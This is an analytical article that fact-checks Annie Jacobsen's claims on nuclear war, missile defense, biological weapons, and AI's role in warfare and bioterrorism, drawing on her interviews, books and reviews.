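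Her outcome doesn't follow from that test rate. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of a hit and the shots are independent, the chance that all four miss is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 percent

At least one of the four interceptors would hit about 94 percent of the time. Four misses would be more likely than not only if each interceptor's success rate were below about 16 percent. Cowen's estimate of a 20 percent chance of stopping the missile with four shots is also very pessimistic, since it implies a success rate of only about 5 percent for each shot.

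The shots might not be independent, since four interceptors that chased the same decoy or followed the same bad radar track would tend to fail together. But even if they always succeeded or failed together, a 50 percent success rate would produce four misses only half the time. Jacobsen's scenario therefore depends on the system performing worse in war than in tests. It may well do so, since an enemy would choose the time and could add decoys, but the commanders' silence is weak support for treating failure as certain.

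Her claim that missile defense can't stop a large attack is better supported. The 44 interceptors would face 1,674 ready-to-launch Russian warheads, by the count she gave Mechanic. She was also right to tell Cowen that Israel's success with Iron Dome, which stops short-range rockets, is a poor guide to defense against long-range missiles. But she went too far in saying that ship-based Aegis systems "cannot" shoot down intercontinental missiles, since a Navy destroyer hit a target built to resemble one in a November 2020 test.

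### Disarmament or deterrence

Jacobsen says she is not a peace activist, but she thinks that more nuclear weapons make people less safe. Her main argument is that no one should have to decide the fate of civilization in six minutes, and she believes that even beginning to disarm would make that situation less likely. She does not insist on eliminating every weapon. She accepts that deterrence between Washington and Moscow has held since 1949, and she worries more about newer nuclear states such as North Korea that lack those decades of practice.

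Her model is Reagan, who watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." She told Mechanic that he then "picked up the phone and called" Mikhail Gorbachev. The story can't be right as she told it, because Reagan saw the film in October 1983, when Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev did not take over until March 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev did later negotiate, and the world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Cowen pointed out that Reagan began with a big military buildup, so the same history can support the view that a country has to be strong before it can bargain.

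Cowen worried mainly that the process of disarming could be dangerous. A country with a small arsenal might lose its second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack, which deterrence depends on. He also argued that nuclear deterrence might be replaced by deterrence with biological weapons, with which the world has much less experience. When Jacobsen called the present system madness, he replied that life offers many kinds of madness and the task is to find the least harmful one.

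They even disagreed about Thomas Schelling, the nuclear strategist who had taught Cowen. Jacobsen read out a 1986 radio interview in which Schelling asked what sane person would kill hundreds of millions of people to stop an enemy from winning. She took it as an old man's change of heart, while Cowen took it as dark humor from someone who still favored nuclear weapons. Schelling's later work is closer to Cowen's reading. In a 2009 essay, "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?", he warned that disarmed countries would stand ready to rebuild their bombs, so any serious crisis could become a race to rearm.

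Cowen also remarked that 12,000 warheads could still produce the war in Jacobsen's book, though a small fraction of them would be enough. The war spreads because leaders have minutes to act on doubtful information, and modest cuts to arsenals would not give them more time. Ending launch on warning, a policy Jacobsen also criticizes, would address that problem more directly and leave in place the second-strike forces that Cowen wants to keep.

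### *Biological War*

Jacobsen said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that while she was reporting *Nuclear War*, officials kept telling her to look at biological weapons next. *Biological War*, published in July 2026, goes from "outbreak to anarchy in six days."

The story starts at the Vector Institute, a Russian laboratory in Siberia. A scientist worried about the work there tries to destroy it and causes an explosion that releases an engineered form of plague. Tourists catch it and carry it home. Liptak describes in *Pathogen induced collapse* how it spreads through a Frankfurt disco, a cruise ship and the homeless camps of Skid Row in Los Angeles, where health officials at first suspect a bad batch of drugs. The authorities impose martial law and shut down the internet, and the president ends up isolated in a bunker. The survivors live in fortified strongholds.

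Jacobsen has real events to draw on. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge program. Western intelligence learned about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and Jacobsen interviewed Christopher Davis, the British intelligence specialist who debriefed him. An accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Officials blamed a gas tank for an explosion at Vector in September 2019, but no pathogen escaped. The State Department still judges that Russia and North Korea have active offensive biological weapons programs.

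Liptak points out that in *Nuclear War*, systems designed for speed work as planned and lead to disaster for everyone, while in *Biological War* the danger comes from the gaps between systems. Doctors misdiagnose the first patients, agencies fail to share what they know, and disease surveys leave out homeless people. Officials can check for weaknesses like these whether or not they believe the plot.

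James Phillips, who worked on biosecurity in Downing Street during the Covid pandemic, reviewed the book in The Spectator (*Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?*, 2026). He had spoken to several of the same experts and thought her list of interviewees excellent. He called the book a better briefing than the one British officials gave in 2020, when they dismissed a cheaply engineered pathogen as more or less science fiction. But he found it too breathless in places, with repeated descriptions of the horrors of plague and a whole page on why an F-16 fighter is useless against disease.

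Phillips expected specialists to quibble with the speed and certainty of the collapse, the failure of lockdowns and the design of the pathogen. He felt these objections would miss the deeper warning, since biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier to use. But the six-day collapse is the book's central claim, so its plausibility matters. Jacobsen bases it on government exercises in which anarchy was a leading fear. Those exercises show what planners worry about, but they are poor evidence of how fast a society would collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people over several years, and most of its kingdoms survived.

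Jacobsen also describes such weapons as easier to make than Phillips does. She said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that, according to officials, a high school student with AI tools could make one in a basement. Phillips wrote that making one still takes more skill and resources than a lone amateur has, although the gap is shrinking.

Specialists disagree about whether worst-case stories help. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon (2026), in *Apocalypse Now*, defended her approach because it makes readers face hard questions about how prepared they are. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, are much more skeptical of such thinking in general, arguing that debate about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious." They write that speculation about future bioweapons makes headlines while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine and Washington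 cuts the staff who understand these threats.

They do not name Jacobsen in that complaint, but it applies to part of her work. Her scenarios are good at exposing weak points but much less useful for deciding which threat deserves the most money, because officials need some idea of how likely each threat is to make that decision.

### Where the "1 in 30" figure comes from

The odds most often linked to *Biological War* are a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next 100 years, compared with 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. They come from summaries of Jacobsen's July 2026 appearance on the podcast Modern Wisdom. Shortform's machine-made summary, *The Secret Government Playbook For A Bioweapon Attack* (2026), credits the odds to the Defense Department in its short version, and its longer version also cites a chart by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Summify's automated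 summary, *Something Scary Is Happening In Biolabs*, credits only Ord.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*) and the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 (AlterNet, 2020, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*). These are his personal estimates, and he warned readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

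The reference to the Defense Department probably comes from a different chart. Jacobsen reprints an unclassified Pentagon presentation that ranks nuclear weapons as the most destructive and biological weapons as the greatest overall threat. She gave no odds when she described it on The Jordan Harbinger Show. Either she mistakenly combined the two charts on Modern Wisdom or the software did.

Ord was also estimating only the risk that a war or an outbreak would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The chance of a nuclear war could be far higher than his 1 in 1,000. Even the war in Jacobsen's book, with 5 billion dead, would count only if the roughly 3 billion survivors could never rebuild.

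## What has she said about AI and automated warfare?

Jacobsen has written about machines in war since 2015, but AI is rarely her main subject. She usually brings it up when discussing other topics, such as DARPA's brain research or the threat of engineered disease.

### Autonomous weapons in *The Pentagon's Brain*

In the closing chapters of *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), a history of DARPA, Jacobsen discusses drones and brain research. She asks whether the agency's study of the human brain might help it build weapons that choose their own targets.

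The Pentagon's interest in such weapons was already public. A November 2012 directive required autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders could use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also required senior officials to approve many new systems, but it did not ban autonomous weapons. In a 2013 DARPA test, an experimental anti-ship missile lost contact with its operators halfway through its flight, as planned, and picked out one of three ships by itself. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous because people had chosen the target in advance.

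DARPA's brain research was public too. The agency put about $50 million into the first year of President Obama's BRAIN Initiative and funded experimental implants meant to restore memory in soldiers with head injuries. Jacobsen visited Allen Macy Dulles, a son of the CIA director, whose wound in the Korean War had left him unable to form lasting memories. She also met Garrett Kenyon, a Los Alamos scientist who was trying to reproduce a primate's visual system on a supercomputer.

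Jacobsen inferred that the two efforts were connected, and that what DARPA learned from injured brains could help it build thinking machines for combat. She had some basis for this, because DARPA had openly funded brain-inspired computer chips since 2008. But nobody has shown that the implant programs contributed to a weapon. The AI that armies use today comes mainly from training software on huge amounts of data, which doesn't require copying a brain.

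She warned that the country could end up with weapons it couldn't control, and that the public tends to find out what DARPA has built long afterward. Her book supports the second claim better, because it describes many programs that stayed secret for decades.

### *First Platoon*: the soldiers and the database

*First Platoon* (2021) is about a more ordinary kind of automation, the use of databases to decide who is an enemy. It follows a platoon of the 73rd Cavalry Regiment in Zhari District, southern Afghanistan, in 2012. On patrol, the soldiers recorded villagers' fingerprints, irises and faces on handheld devices. Most had little idea what the program was for, according to the book's page on Jacobsen's website.

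The program began in Iraq, where FBI agents taught Defense Department staff to lift fingerprints from bomb parts so that they could find the bomb makers. The Pentagon then took it over. Jacobsen explained in NPR's *'First Platoon' Examines How War On Terror Birthed Pentagon's Biometrics ID System* that from about 2010 the Pentagon built a billion-dollar system in Afghanistan modeled on American policing, courts and prisons. The platoon was in effect doing police patrols, and its scans went into the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), where analysts could compare them with prints from bombs. Her sources included John Woodward, a former director of the Pentagon's biometrics office. Boston University's *Woodward Featured in New Book on Warfare* describes his part in the book.

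The Pentagon wanted to catalogue 80 percent of Afghans. Jacobsen told NPR that this meant about 25 million people, but her website gives 25 million as the country's whole population, which would make the target about 20 million. She said outsiders don't know whether the military reached it, because the Defense Department guards the figures. The New York Times, however, reported in November 2011 that the authorities had records on about 1.1 million Afghans.

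The system sometimes worked as intended. In June 2012 it identified a senior Taliban operative from an earlier scan, and soldiers arrested him. But Jacobsen said that the defense officials who set it up admitted many mistakes, and that someone at the FBI would probably say it had failed.

Software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, let troops search such records alongside surveillance video and intelligence reports. WIRED's introduction to an excerpt from the book, quoted on Annie Jacobsen's website, says the results "can be used to make life-or-death decisions." In the excerpt, a surveillance operator called Kevin spends his days watching the area through a camera on a tethered balloon. He has learned to recognize a man in a purple hat who plants bombs. When the military mistakes a farmer on a tractor for that man and prepares to kill him, Kevin insists that they have the wrong person.

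It shows how a confident identification can go beyond the evidence, although it appears to depend on Kevin's own account. Troops also had reasons to like the software. Fortune reported that soldiers told Palantir's Doug Philippone it had saved lives. Philippone was selling it, but government auditors agreed with troops that the Army's own system was so clunky it often sat unplugged under desks.

### The Lorance case

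First Lieutenant Clint Lorance took over the platoon in July 2012 after its leader was wounded. On his fourth day he ordered his men to fire on three Afghans riding a motorcycle. After the first shot, the three stopped and stood beside the motorcycle. Lorance urged his men to keep shooting, and they killed two of the riders while the third ran away. Members of his platoon testified against him, and in 2013 a court-martial convicted him of murdering both men. He received a 19-year sentence and lost several appeals. President Trump pardoned him on November 15, 2019. The New York City Bar Association's *Report by the Military and Veterans Affairs Committee* (2023) condemned the pardons of Lorance and two other Army officers.

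Lorance's supporters argued that biometric records tied the dead men to Taliban bomb-making. Jacobsen investigated the claim and concluded that the men were grape farmers. One of Lorance's lawyers, using data files he had kept, had matched them to known bomb makers with similar names. The lawyer reportedly answered that "biometrics is not an exact science."

William McMichael, in a favorable review for HistoryNet, called this a "bombshell finding" and thought her case was convincing. It is probably the strongest reporting in the book, because she checks a specific claim against records instead of relying on one man's memory.

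Biometric Update's *Misuse of biometric system won accused U.S. war criminal a presidential pardon* was more reserved. The trade site noted that the men who won the pardon may not have used ABIS at all, and that the White House already seemed eager to pardon soldiers accused of war crimes. Lorance had also allegedly told his men not to take biometrics from the bodies. If so, there were no fresh prints to compare, and the false match came from people misusing names and files. The case is weak evidence that the matching technology fails, but it supports Jacobsen's broader point that officials can treat a database result as proof without asking how it was produced.

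She may also overstate how much the data mattered to the pardon. A Washington Post investigation, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Casualties of war* (2020), called Fox News host Sean Hannity "the man most responsible for persuading Trump." The Post drew on the trial transcript and interviews with 15 members of the platoon. Hannity's campaign and the biometric file could both have helped, but Trump pardoned the other two officers without any similar file. Even a correct match would not have shown that Lorance knew who the men were when he ordered the shooting.

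### Her argument about identification by data

Jacobsen's larger worry is governments sorting whole populations this way. She told NPR that biometric databases divide people "into us and them," separating civilians from insurgents abroad and law-abiding citizens from potential threats at home. McMichael pointed out that more than 1,000 American counties now use algorithms that draw on surveillance and facial recognition, in some cases to predict where crimes will happen.

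She also compared the Afghan program with China's mass collection of biometrics from Uyghurs, and said China had "in essence" taken a page from the Pentagon's playbook. The two programs are similar, but that doesn't show that China copied the Pentagon. China had its own long history of registering and watching its citizens.

Palantir's software has since become much more central to American targeting. Its Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, cautioned in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that this speed "doesn't have to be because of AI." One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored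 warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

### AI and the six-minute decision

People often worry that AI will become part of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and rules a country uses to detect a nuclear attack and order a launch. Jacobsen has said little about this in her main interviews on *Nuclear War*. AI doesn't come up in her April 2024 conversation with Mechanic. On Conversations with Tyler in May 2025, Cowen suggested that AI could become "a kind of weapon" that replaces nuclear arms as a deterrent. She replied that biological weapons were a "different lane" and returned to the history of deterrence.

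Her main complaint is that a person, the president, would have only six minutes to make a decision in a nuclear war. When Cowen asked whom she would want advising the president, she refused to choose anyone. Two former defense secretaries, William Perry and Leon Panetta, had told her that most presidents know little about their part in a nuclear war. Better briefings might help with that, but they wouldn't give a president more time to decide.

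Jacobsen objects to one person having only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which is a separate problem from automation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement leaves in place the arrangement she objects to.

Faster software would not necessarily make the decision easier either. In her scenario, the president asks how anyone knows that the incoming missile is nuclear, and she told Mechanic that nobody does. It could be carrying a biological weapon. An AI system might track the missile sooner or sort real warnings from false ones, which could be very valuable, but it could not identify what is inside the warhead without that information from the sensors.

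She was more forthcoming about drones, telling Cowen she was surprised that nobody had yet carried out a serious drone attack inside the United States and feared a first one would inspire imitators. This was her own expectation, and she didn't attribute it to officials.

### AI and biological weapons

AI became a regular theme in her interviews only with *Biological War*. On Brian Keating's podcast *Into the Impossible*, recorded for the book's release in July 2026, she said that a kid in a basement with "an AI system like Claude" could "potentially" make a bioweapon. In August she told Bennett on PBS, without that qualifier, that AI had made the barrier so low that high-ranking officials were telling her a malicious person in a basement "with very little knowledge of biology" could do it.

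She did not name the officials, so it is hard to know what they meant. They might have meant that AI can now explain things that once took years of study, which is a much smaller claim than that a beginner could complete the work. The Pentagon threat ranking she cited in the same interview doesn't show what an amateur with a chatbot can do.

Her other 2026 appearances carried softer versions. The show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *First 24 Hours of a Bioweapon Attack* say only that AI "may lower barriers" to engineering pathogens. Although the institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, the "AI and detection" chapter takes up less than ten minutes of the interview, which runs for more than 80. In September, GZERO Media's *Bioweapons, AI, and the end of the world, with Annie Jacobsen* (2026) introduced her by saying that AI is "rapidly lowering the barriers to knowledge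 and expertise," but that wording is the outlet's.

The plot of *Biological War* doesn't depend on the basement claim, since the pathogen comes from a state laboratory and updates a Soviet project that began almost 50 years ago. Phillips, the former Downing Street adviser who reviewed the book for The Spectator, praised Jacobsen for not dramatizing an attack by a lone individual, since a detailed story might give someone ideas. We can therefore learn a lot from her research on the Soviet program about what a government with many scientists could attempt, but very little about what a teenager could.

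Phillips still has the best short answer to the basement remark, which is that a lone amateur can't yet do such work. But he takes the risk seriously. In 2020 he told a Downing Street meeting that five years earlier, in a laboratory, he had seen people do much of what its experts called impossible.

Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University whose laboratory designs viruses, took a similarly measured view in an October 2026 interview for War on the Rocks, Kaelber and Wiley's *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). He argued that the danger is real but not the civilization-ending threat some people imagine. He also thinks much of the current safety debate focuses on the wrong targets. Kaelber was discussing viruses, and Jacobsen's invented pathogen is a bacterium, so his judgment doesn't settle how plausible her plot is, but it does count against the inference that easier design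 would lead to the end of civilization.

There is still good reason to take her concern seriously. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) notes that a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon." Anthropic, which makes Claude, tightened its safeguards as a precaution in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that its newest model would give people with basic technical training meaningful help with such weapons. It had not found that the model could do so, but AI systems have become far more capable since then. The view that AI is not there yet but is getting closer fits this evidence better than what Jacobsen told PBS.

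Her recommendations have little to do with AI itself. On The Jordan Harbinger Show she called for a pause in risky gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens to give them new properties, and for leaders to stop treating the threat as a partisan issue. When Keating asked how scientists should decide which work to avoid, she said she couldn't answer because she isn't a scientist. Phillips pointed to a more specific weakness, which is that screening of synthetic DNA orders is still voluntary in Britain. Stronger checks there would apply whether or not a customer had used AI.

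In these interviews, Jacobsen treats AI as a tool that a dangerous person might use. She says very little about AI systems acting on their own or about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Her 2015 warning about autonomous weapons is the closest she has come to discussing either.
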